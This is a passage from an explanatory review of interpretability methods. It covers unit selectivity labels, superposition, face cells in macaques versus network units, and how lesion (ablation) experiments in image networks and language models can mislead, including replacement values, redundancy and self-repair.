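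The researchers then checked how typical this was. Two people looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences had strongly activated a unit or been drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that had strongly activated a unit, but in only 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they seldom held across collections. Each unit averaged 2.5 different patterns over the study's four collections.

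Random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves, with a pattern in 82% of cases. Zhou, Bau and their co-authors found the opposite in image networks. One plausible reason is that a convolutional network applies a function to each feature map separately, usually replacing negative values with zero, which gives each map a distinct role. The lists of numbers that pass between a transformer's layers don't go through such a step, so nothing comparable ties a concept to one coordinate.

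Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. If the 768 numbers are treated as coordinates in a space, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The ten sentences that activate a unit most are those farthest in a particular direction. Within one collection, these sentences are often close together, so they resemble one another whatever the direction. In another collection, the farthest sentences come from a different part of the space and share something else.

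Some concepts did follow a direction more widely. In the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of unit 275 increased. The researchers counted such trends over many pairs of units and words. About 27% of the pairs showed a trend in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections, but only 7.4% showed one in both.

Some researchers advise testing every unit's label on several collections of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for units that seem to promote one particular next word. Its researchers used text from the Pile, a large mixture of smaller datasets, and checked that the passages that activated each unit most came from at least two of those datasets. They acknowledge that they could still misinterpret a unit if it reached its maximum in only one kind of text, and they did not study the units' behaviour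 at lower activations.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, took a similar precaution with images. They called a feature map selective for pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures only if it responded most strongly to the same class in two separate collections. With three classes, many maps would pass this test by chance, so they compared the number that passed with the overlap between random sets of maps. The number that passed was higher in every layer of a trained VGG-16 network. From the fifth layer onwards, it was also higher than in a network with random weights.

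### More features than units

A unit may also have no single correct label, even with ideal test material, because the network uses it for several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across several units.

Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations can be negative, and has to represent three features:

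| Feature in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's row, adds the products and replaces any negative result with zero. A picture of a clock then gives (−0.5)² + 0.87², or about 1, for "clock", and −0.5 for both "face" and "bridge", which becomes zero. The next layer can therefore read all three features perfectly from two units, as long as only one appears at a time. If a picture contains both a face and a clock, their activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both register at only half strength. The arrangement therefore works best when features are rare and seldom occur together, and most things a network might need to recognise are absent from most pictures.

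A localiser would label Unit 2 a clock unit, since only clocks give it a positive activation. But the next layer depends on it just as much to identify bridges. If a researcher fixed its activation at zero, the network would output 0.25 for "clock" and 0.25 for "bridge" whether it was shown a clock or a bridge, so it couldn't tell them apart. The label would therefore be misleading about the unit's function, even though the recordings were accurate.

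How common mixed responses are depends on what counts as a separate category. Dyck (2025) selected face, body and mixed units in a network, then tested them on new pictures of faces, bodies and objects. The units kept their preferences but formed a continuum from faces to bodies rather than distinct groups. In the middle and later layers, a decoder could identify people's faces better from the face and mixed units than from the body units or units with no preference. The mixed units thus carried useful information about faces, but a strict localiser like the one Prince and colleagues used would have excluded them. Units that respond to both faces and bodies are weaker evidence of superposition than units that respond to both faces and bridges would be. Faces and bodies look alike in some ways and often appear together, so a unit could respond to both because of a shared feature.

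### Faces, or features that faces have

Units that seem to respond only to faces may likewise respond to general visual features, such as roundness or symmetry, that faces happen to have to a high degree. Vinken, Prince and colleagues, in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, tested this in macaques by recording from the regions that respond most to faces while the animals looked at hundreds of other objects. The cells' responses to these objects were graded, and the researchers could predict from them alone how strongly a cell preferred faces. Colour and simple shape didn't explain the relationship, but the features in networks trained on general objects did. They conclude that a face cell is best described by a direction in a general space of objects, with faces lying far along it.

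Other recordings suggest that the cells' preferences differ from what people mean by a face. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) showed eight macaques both objects that people see as faces and similar objects that people don't. The face cells responded more to the illusory faces, even after the researchers cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them, which made it much harder for people to see a face. Most of the effect came from the quarters that contained the "eyes". People's ratings of how face-like each picture looked explained at most about 2% of the variation in a typical face cell's responses.

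Ritchie and colleagues found that responses declined smoothly across 720 concepts, and they conclude more generally that "one cannot infer selectivity from selective sampling". They also argue that researchers have used artificial networks to confirm the familiar categories rather than to test them. They propose that these parts of the brain represent whatever is relevant to an activity such as socialising or finding a way through a park. For a jogger who wants to avoid a woman walking a dog, the woman's gaze and the dog's lead are as relevant to navigation as the path is. They don't dispute that the responses to faces are robust and repeatable.

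In March 2026, *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, by Shi, Bi and colleagues, complicated the case against face-specific cells with a more detailed recording. The researchers showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described each picture by 60 numbers derived from AlexNet's activations. They then worked out, separately for faces and for objects, which direction in that 60-dimensional space increased each cell's response most. If a cell uses one general code, the two directions should be the same.

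The directions for faces and objects were similar at first, between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Then the direction for faces changed, while the one for objects stayed the same. In one face region, 62% of the cells reversed their preferences among faces along the two main dimensions. The later responses also carried more information about whose face it was. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first detect a face with a general code and then switch to a specialised one to identify it. Vinken and colleagues had not analysed how the cells' preferences changed over time.

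AlexNet's units showed no such split when Shi and colleagues analysed them in the same way. Each unit in a network of this kind produces one activation per picture, so it could hardly have switched. The general-feature account may therefore describe an artificial face unit better than the face cells it was meant for. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, told The Transmitter in *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* that the field should give up strict definitions that give a cell a fixed response to particular stimuli.

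### Comparing face units with the face area

Many studies of selective units aim to explain the brain. The same localiser finds both a network's face units and the fusiform face area, so the units might serve as a model of that area. Prince and colleagues found some support for this. They fitted a small number of positive weights between units and points in the brain scans, and could then use each group of selective units to predict responses in the matching human region.

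Dipani and Ratan Murty set a higher standard by asking whether a network's selective units resemble a human brain region as closely as the same region in another person does. They compared responses to 515 photographs across 35 models and nine brain regions in eight people. Between people, the typical correlation was 0.71 for a region's overall response and 0.47 for the finer pattern of responses. For the networks' units, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.21, and no model reached the human level in any region. The selective units were also neither necessary nor sufficient to predict the matching regions' responses.

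Some mismatches were specific enough to suggest what the units were missing. The human face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, the scene region responds less when people are present, and the body region is not very sensitive to clothing. The networks' corresponding units reproduced none of these patterns. A localiser that contrasts faces with houses would not detect these differences, because they show up only in pictures that contain animals, clothes or people in a landscape.

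### Why researchers still begin with recordings

Recordings remain the natural starting point, mainly because they take little computation. Running the 1,584 pictures in Prince and colleagues' localiser through a network once gives a score for every unit in every layer. Disabling one unit at a time in AlexNet's last convolutional layer would mean repeating the whole test 43,264 times. Testing every pair would take about 936 million repetitions, and even that would miss effects that depend on larger groups. Recordings reduce the candidates to a number that is practical to test. Ritchie and colleagues similarly say that research on selectivity in the brain tied categories to fairly distinct regions, which made it easier to intervene in those regions directly.

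Recordings can also prove a label wrong without any intervention. The responses of BERT's unit 221 to the novels and Wikipedia passages showed that it was not a song-title unit. A label that holds across many varied datasets and fits no unit in an untrained copy of the network is a much better hypothesis than one based on the ten strongest responses in a single dataset.

Recordings don't show which signals a network relies on. In Baek and colleagues' untrained networks, a classifier could detect faces about as well from the units selective for other categories as from the face units, because the other units also responded differently to faces and to other pictures. In a trained network, the later layers could use the face units, the other units or both, and the recorded activations could be the same in each case. To find out which they use, a researcher has to switch off one group and see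 whether the network still recognises faces.

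## How a lesion experiment works and how it can mislead

In a lesion experiment, which many papers call an ablation, researchers switch off units in a trained network to see what it can no longer do. They test the network, disable the chosen units without changing anything else, and repeat the tests. A drop in performance shows that the network depended on those units in some way. But the size of the drop, and even which category the network gets worse at, can depend on how many units the researchers disable, what replaces their activations, and which tasks and comparison lesions the study includes.

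### A network with four units

Suppose a network has to label each picture "face" or "object". Units A, B and C have an activation of 1 for every face and 0 for every object. Unit D has an activation of 1 for every picture. The readout ignores A and gives the answer "face" whenever

2B + 2C − D ≥ 0.

A face scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and an object scores −1, so the intact network makes no mistakes. A localiser would pick out A, B and C, which all have a face selectivity index of 1, and leave out D, whose index is 0.

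Setting A to zero changes nothing, because the readout gives it no weight. A is perfectly selective, and the network doesn't use it.

Setting only B or only C to zero also changes no answers. Faces score 1 instead of 3, which is still enough for the label "face", and objects still score −1. But with both at zero, faces score −1 and the network labels them all "object". B and C are redundant because they carry the same information, so a researcher who disabled units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network needs none of its face units.

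Setting D to zero raises the score for objects to 0, so the network labels every object "face". It still labels every face correctly. D responds equally to faces and objects, but removing it causes errors only on objects because D sets the threshold that the face units have to reach.

Disabling A, B and C together eliminates face recognition, so a researcher could conclude that all three are important, even though A contributes nothing. If the cut-off had kept only two of the three, the researcher might have disabled A and B, or A and C, and found no effect.

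Accuracy for each category is a misleading measure of these deficits. After losing B and C, the network gets every object right only because it labels everything "object". After losing D, it labels everything "face". In both cases the network can no longer tell faces from objects, so informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, falls from 1 to 0. To find out whether a lesion affects faces in particular, a researcher needs separate tasks, such as naming people and naming products, so that a bias towards answering "object" isn't mistaken for skill with objects.

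### How many units to disable

Researchers can test every pair of units in the toy network, but a large network has too many pairs, so they usually disable groups instead. They might start with the top 1% of units from a localiser, then the top 5%, and so on, and plot performance against lesion size to get a dose curve. For B and C, accuracy on faces stays at 100% with one disabled and drops to 0% with both disabled. Testing only one lesion size could miss this sudden drop.

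Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found redundancy in a network with 30 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. Disabling two units at once did more damage than the summed effects of disabling each alone. Some lesions improved accuracy on one digit. For example, disabling one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7%, perhaps only because the damaged network answered "5" more often.

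Large networks can have a lot of spare capacity. Barrett and colleagues cite ablation studies that removed more than 85% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance. A small lesion may therefore have no visible effect even on a task that uses the units, while a very large one will damage every task. Lesions of intermediate size give the useful results, but a researcher can't know the right range in advance.

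The researcher also has to test the network before training it further. When Meyes and colleagues retrained a damaged image network, it regained most of its lost accuracy within a single round, even when they had removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer. The remaining units can learn to compensate during retraining, so a test afterwards would reveal little about what the removed units had been doing.

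### What to put in place of the activation

The simplest way to disable a unit is to set its activation to zero. Cutting all its outgoing weights has the same effect on the next layer. Cutting its incoming weights does too, unless the unit adds a constant to its weighted sum, in which case it may continue to send that constant.

Setting a unit to zero can give it a very unusual activation. Unit 2 in the earlier comparison of selectivity measures averaged 10 for faces and 9 for other pictures, with a standard deviation of 1, so zero is nine standard deviations below its average for non-face pictures. If the next layer has learned to cancel a steady 9, its sums will now be far lower than any it had in training, and we may learn little about faces from the resulting errors.

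The problem can spread in a transformer because every component adds its output to the same running lists of numbers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task could therefore disrupt later components that are relevant. The researchers had to keep more of a model intact when they zeroed the other components than when they replaced each of those components' outputs with its mean.

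The mean comes from a reference set of inputs. If half the reference pictures for the toy network are faces, the means are 0.5 for A, B and C, and 1 for D. The choice between zero and the mean then changes the result of every lesion except that of A:

| Units disabled | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | No errors | No errors |
| B alone, or C alone | No errors | All objects wrong |
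| B and C | All faces wrong | All objects wrong |
| D | All objects wrong | No errors |

When B is fixed at its mean, objects score 2 × 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 0, which is just enough to produce the answer "face". The result also depends on the proportion of faces in the reference set. If only 40% of its pictures were faces, B's mean would be 0.4, objects would score −0.2, and the lesion would cause no errors.

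D looks vital when it is set to zero and useless when it is replaced with its mean, because its activation never varies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with its mean deletes only information that varies across the reference set and preserves whatever is constant. Zeroing D therefore shows that the network needs its constant output, while using the mean shows that D carries no information about which picture is on the input. Since selectivity concerns how responses vary, the mean is usually the more relevant test of a selective unit. However, the mean can be a value the unit never takes in the intact network. B's mean is 0.5, for example, but its activation is always 0 or 1.

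Another option, resampling, replaces a unit's activation with its activation on a different input, so the value is one that the unit really produces. But it may carry false information. If B and C take their activations from another picture, the toy network will label that picture instead. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of the information that the unit carried. Spoofing also includes replacements that conflict with the network's other activations and produce a combination that did not occur in training.

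Researchers can limit spoofing by taking the replacement activation from a closely matched input, such as the same sentence with different names, though many tasks have no obvious matched inputs. Adding random noise to the original activation is a gentler lesion, but it leaves some of the original information in place.

Li and Janson propose searching for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a unit's activity. They argue that any further damage from a different replacement must be spoofing, because the best constant also removes all information about the input. In the toy network, replacing any one unit with a suitable constant causes no errors. Only replacing B and C together does damage that no choice of constants can prevent.

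They tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences that end in the name of the person who receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the apparent importance of these components therefore came from the choice of replacement. The test covered only one model and one task, and finding the best constant takes a separate search for each component. A precaution that takes less computation is to repeat the lesion with a second replacement and check whether the conclusion still holds.

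### Whether kinds of damage are equivalent

Researchers who use small networks to model brain damage have long assumed that the method of damage makes little difference. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested this assumption by comparing five methods: cutting a random share of the connections, adding noise to the weights, removing units, adding noise to the activations, and multiplying all the weights by the same fraction.

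Their first case was a network that links the names, appearance and descriptions of 48 animals, fruits and artefacts through a shared hub of units. In 2007, Lambon Ralph and colleagues had reported that cutting connections in this network harmed its naming of animals and artefacts about equally, while adding noise to the weights harmed its naming of animals more. They suggested that two brain diseases with different symptoms might damage the same system in these two ways.

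Guest and colleagues trained 20 copies of the network on each of two sets of items. Most kinds of damage are random, so a single lesion is unreliable evidence, and they damaged every copy ten times at each level of severity. They reproduced the earlier result with one set. With the other, cutting connections impaired performance on artefacts more than on animals. Adding noise to the weights still impaired performance on animals more, but the difference was smaller than before.

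Guest and colleagues traced the difference to the items. Animals averaged about 42 features each in the first set and 36 in the second. When the researchers gave the animals in the second set about as many features as those in the first, the network behaved as it had with the first set. Animals also resemble one another more closely than artefacts do, which makes them easier to confuse. Guest and colleagues conclude that the number of features and the ease of confusion have opposite effects on how well the network handles an item after connections are cut, so the cuts harm performance on animals and artefacts equally only when the two effects balance.

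In their second case, a model of routine sequences of actions, every method except scaling the weights had equivalent effects. They conclude that the method is most likely to matter when groups of items differ statistically, as animals and artefacts do. Faces and objects also differ this way, so the choice of method may affect the results of a study of face units.

In the first case, the lesions damaged the network at random rather than targeting animal or artefact units, yet performance still fell more on one category than on the other. A category-specific deficit therefore does not by itself show that a lesion hit units specialised for that category.

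### Comparison lesions and other tasks

Comparing the lesion with random lesions of the same size shows how much of the deficit would follow from losing any set of that many units. It also shows whether the network's face recognition is easier to disrupt than its object recognition. The researcher needs many random draws because a few units may be vital, and a single draw could happen to include or miss them. Of the six possible pairs of units in the toy network, zeroing one pair abolishes face recognition, zeroing any of three others makes the network mislabel objects, and zeroing either of the remaining two has no effect.

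Random units may differ from the selective ones in ways unrelated to faces. If the selective units are more active, zeroing them removes more of the next layer's input, so the researcher should also try random units with similar average activations. Zeroing units with large weights has a similar effect. Barrett and colleagues report that the summed size of a feature map's weights is one of the best predictors of its importance. The comparison units should also come from the same layer as the selective ones, because Meyes and colleagues found that some layers matter far more than others.

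Some studies compare the effect of lesioning the most selective units with that of lesioning the least selective. If both lesions do equal damage to face recognition, selectivity isn't a good guide to which units matter for it. But the least selective units are a poor baseline on their own, because they may include units that are always silent, whose loss can't do any damage, or units like D, whose loss is disastrous.

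Even a well-matched random lesion can't establish specialisation, as Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, demonstrated with five language models and six tasks, including addition and science questions. They used attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of a model contributes to an answer, to select the parts that mattered most for each task. They then compared the effect of zeroing those parts with the effect of zeroing a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

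necessity = (accuracy after random lesion − accuracy after chosen lesion) / intact accuracy.

When the parts were large components, such as whole attention heads, necessity was clearly positive for five of the six tasks. But the chosen components were hardly specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own components lowered its accuracy only slightly more than disabling those chosen for other tasks. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one way of calculating attribution scores and 5.4 points with another. The sets overlapped heavily, so most of the chosen components were ones the model needs across tasks.

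The gap grew to 29.4 and 26.8 points when Li and Subramani selected individual neurons instead. A lesion of large components can thus hide specialisation among the smaller units inside them. They reached the same conclusions when they replaced activations with means. They measured all the losses on examples they had not used to choose the units.

### When later layers make up for the loss

B and C are redundant even though neither reacts to the loss of the other. In a deep network, later units can also change their activations when an earlier unit stops working, which can hide the damage.

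McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its activations with ones from other prompts. A transformer's layers add their outputs together, so the researchers could calculate each layer's direct effect, which is how much it raised the score of the model's preferred answer by itself. They compared this with the total effect, which is how much the score fell when they disabled the layer and let all the later layers respond.

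They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since a lesion may also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. After some lesions, a later attention layer contributed more than it had before. Some of the small networks in the late layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but this model had trained without it.

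Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's lost contribution, so the lesion improved the prediction.

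Possibly 30% of the effect came from rescaling. Before the readout, a transformer rescales its final list of numbers to a standard overall size. Removing one contribution usually makes the numbers smaller overall, so the rescaling magnifies everything that remains. In one small model, zeroing a head in the last layer could raise the correct word's score even when the head had been contributing to it.

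Researchers still disagree about the rest. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on after a lesion. Suppose the toy network had a later unit that always subtracted 70% of what B added to the score. For a face, B would add 2 and the later unit would subtract 1.4. Disabling B would remove both effects, so the score would fall by only 0.6, and it would look as if the network had repaired 70% of the damage.

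To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in the main units that four language models use to judge statements true or false. They moved it in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. A backup that switched on at some point should produce a bend in the results. They found that a straight line fitted well:

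contribution = *a* + *γλ*,

where *a* is a constant for each kind of statement and *γ* is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 later units or directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had picked candidates whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may be different elsewhere in a model.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down, the correction changed roughly in proportion. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so this kind of correction can't explain the self-repair found in GPT-2.

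Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, attribute the same kind of behaviour in GPT-2 small to dormant backups. Three heads normally supply the correct name in the sentence task that Li and Janson also used. Disabling all three changed the correct name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Disabling them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

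Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup in an intact network can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit by its activation, its gradient or the effect of disabling it alone. They solve this by disabling the main heads first, then testing which other heads have become more important. Ahmad and colleagues studied the same task in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads they could test, they classified seven as counterweights.

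The disagreement affects how to interpret a small lesion effect. If other parts of the network normally cancel most of what a unit adds, the unit's net contribution is small and the lesion measures it correctly. If other parts take over only after the damage, the unit contributes more in the intact network than the lesion suggests. A single lesion could give the same result in both cases, so to distinguish them a researcher has to measure how later units respond at several lesion strengths, or disable the likely replacements as well.

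### What a lesion study should report

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticise studies in which researchers never specify what result would count against their hypothesis. A lesion result would count against specialisation if, after the researcher had allowed for general damage, the lesion harmed other tasks as much as the task of interest.

Imagine a network that names both people and products with 90% accuracy. Disabling 100 face-selective units reduces accuracy to 50% for people and 85% for products, while disabling 100 matched random units leaves both at 86% on average. The face lesion has cost 36 points more than the random lesions for people, but only 1 point more for products. That difference of 35 points is evidence that the units are specialised for faces, provided that the study also reports:

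- The effect size on each task, with the intact accuracy and the accuracy of guessing. Changes in the underlying scores should accompany changes in accuracy, because a score can fall a long way, as it did when the toy network lost B, before any answer changes.
- The spread of results across many random lesions, matched for number of units, layer and typical activation, and the result with at least one other replacement value. If one random lesion in five also reduced accuracy on people to 50%, the face lesion would be unremarkable.
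- Several off-target tasks that are about as hard as naming people. Telling apart breeds of dog or models of car would be a better comparison than telling cats from lorries, which a damaged network might still manage with very little information.
- A dose curve for every task, from a handful of units up to the point where the random lesions also do serious harm. A gap that appears at only one lesion size may be due to chance or to a threshold.
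- Results on pictures that played no part in choosing the units, the lesion size or the replacement values. Otherwise, the researcher may have picked the combination that happened to produce the largest gap on those particular pictures.

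## Lesions of selective units in image networks

In 2018, in the paper that introduced their class selectivity index, Morcos and colleagues tested whether image networks depend more on selective units than on other units. They found that disabling selective units did no more damage than disabling others. Other researchers spent the next few years working out why, and most of that debate concerned single units. When researchers disabled whole groups of units specialised for faces, objects or scenes, the damage was severe and depended on which group they had chosen.

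### Single units and the total loss

Morcos and colleagues studied why some networks do well on new pictures while others memorise their training examples. They disabled units in random order and found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new pictures withstood lesions better than the five that did worst. Good performance on new pictures seemed to go with less reliance on any one unit, which raised the question of how much the highly selective units contributed.

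They used three networks. The smallest had two hidden layers and recognised handwritten digits. The other two were convolutional, with 11 layers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 50 layers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map. For each unit, they calculated its selectivity index, set its activation to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class.

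In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, highly selective maps were no more important than others. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, they found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers and that selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later layers.

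Morcos and colleagues also studied batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread. Networks trained with it withstood lesions better, and their feature maps were less selective. They therefore suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and warned that studying a network through such units could mislead researchers. They had measured selectivity only for whole classes, and noted that selectivity for simpler features might give a different result.

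Replacing activations with zero probably did not exaggerate the damage. In the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing feature maps at their means did more harm than setting them to zero, the opposite of what Li and Janson later found in GPT-2 small. One likely reason is that these networks replace negative sums with zero, so zero is a normal activation for most of their units.

### Losses that disappear in an average

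Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a specialised unit because it averages over all classes. In a network with 365 classes, a lesion that lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and doesn't affect the others lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

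Researchers trained AlexNet and an 18-layer network on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then disabled one feature map at a time and measured accuracy for every class on new pictures. One unit in the AlexNet trained on scenes responded most strongly to beds. Without it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Disabling a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, disabling the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

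Some of those smaller losses could be chance, because each is the worst result among 365 classes with 200 pictures each. If a lesion changed the answer for 10% of the pictures at random, from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right, the worst-hit class would still typically lose 6 or 7 percentage points. A loss of 50 points is far larger than that. As a control, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, each spread across the whole layer. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit.

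The more selective a unit was, the more removing it harmed the worst-hit class and the less it harmed overall accuracy, so the two papers' measurements are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. It was right for 38% of units from two networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses. A unit's responses are thus a good clue to its function, but a label based on them would still name the wrong class for about six units in ten.

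A class usually depends on several units. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on Places. For each class, they ranked the units by how much the loss of each one reduced the network's ability to tell that class from all others. They did the ranking on training pictures and then disabled groups of units and tested the network on new ones. Guessing would give 50% in the test for ski resorts and 0.27% in the test for all classes:

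| Units left working | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across the other classes. Disabling a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while disabling the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points.

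These groups must overlap, because 365 classes with 20 units each make 7,300 places for only 512 units. On average, a unit belongs to about 14 groups. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in many other scenes. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to the most classes also matched such visual concepts best. This helps explain why class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance. A snow unit can be vital to several classes and still have a modest selectivity index, because it responds to all of them.

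Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found a similar conflict between one class and the rest. They deleted single units from two 4,096-unit layers near the end of AlexNet and VGG-19, and measured the loss on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks recognised well. In the earlier layer, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. In the later layer, the correlation was about −0.1 for both networks.

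Only a minority of selective units fit the claim in the paper's full title that deleting them "improves classification performance". In AlexNet's earlier layer, 2,048 units had above-median selectivity, and deleting a single unit lowered the loss for 597 of them (29%). The changes were also tiny. Deleting one highly selective unit lowered the loss by 0.05%, while deleting a less selective one raised it by 0.29%.

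Kanda and colleagues then found that deleting one of the 597 units typically raised the loss for the class containing the picture that activated the unit most, and lowered it for the other classes. The lower loss for the other classes is almost guaranteed by how the researchers chose the units, because they kept only those whose deletion lowered the total loss, and the other 999 classes make up nearly all of that total. The higher loss for the one class doesn't follow from this choice, so it is better evidence that the network used these units. When the researchers deleted many units at once, accuracy was highest if the remaining network had both selective and less selective units.

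### Redundancy and depth

Averaging over classes can't explain all of the 2018 results. The digit dataset and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each, so if removing a unit lowered accuracy on one class by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by 5 points, which is hard to miss.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that redundancy and depth also matter. They trained small networks without convolutions on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with at least 35 copies of each to average out chance differences. They treated each unit as simply on or off and measured its selectivity by comparing how often it was on for one class with how often it was on overall:

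K = the largest value, over all classes *c*, of Σ P(*t* | *c*) log₂ [P(*t* | *c*) / P(*t*)],

where the sum covers the two states *t*, on and off. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for every 7 and for nothing else scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3. A unit that is on for half the pictures in every class scores 0. Unlike the class selectivity index, K gives equal credit to a unit that is off for every 7 and on for everything else.

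They then ranked the units and disabled more and more of them, starting from the top or the bottom. When they ranked all the units in a network together, their results resembled those of Morcos and colleagues. In digit networks trained with dropout, for example, disabling the units that carried the least information about the class did much more damage than disabling random units. Nearly all of these units were in the first hidden layer, where they detected general features that the second layer needed to recognise any digit.

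Pooling units from different layers can thus reverse the correlation between selectivity and importance. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivity scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and disabling them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points. Two units in a late layer have scores of 0.7 and 0.8, and disabling them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units, higher selectivity tends to go with a smaller loss of accuracy. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

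When Amjad and colleagues ranked the units in each layer separately by selectivity, disabling the most selective units generally did more damage than disabling random ones. In the second hidden layer of the clothing networks, disabling the least selective units also did more damage than disabling random ones. The link between selectivity and importance was weaker in networks trained with batch normalisation, and in those whose units used a smooth S-shaped function instead of replacing negative sums with zero.

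The fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks was highly redundant. The researchers had to disable about 250 of its most informative units to destroy the network's ability to classify pictures, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. In such a layer, disabling one unit at a time would make every unit look unimportant, as it did for units B and C in the four-unit network.

Scores for single units can also miss units that are useful only in combination. Amjad and colleagues describe an example with two units, each on half the time, where a picture belongs to the first class if exactly one of them is on. Each unit is on equally often for both classes, so its selectivity is zero, but together the two units determine the class. Disabling either one would reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

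Amjad and colleagues say their results seem to conflict with those of Morcos and colleagues because the latter pooled layers. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately and still found no positive relationship between a unit's selectivity and its importance in their convolutional networks. Those networks used batch normalisation, which weakened the relationship in Amjad's experiments too. Morcos and colleagues also tested whether selective units mattered by disabling one unit at a time, so redundancy could have hidden the importance of selective units in the later layers.

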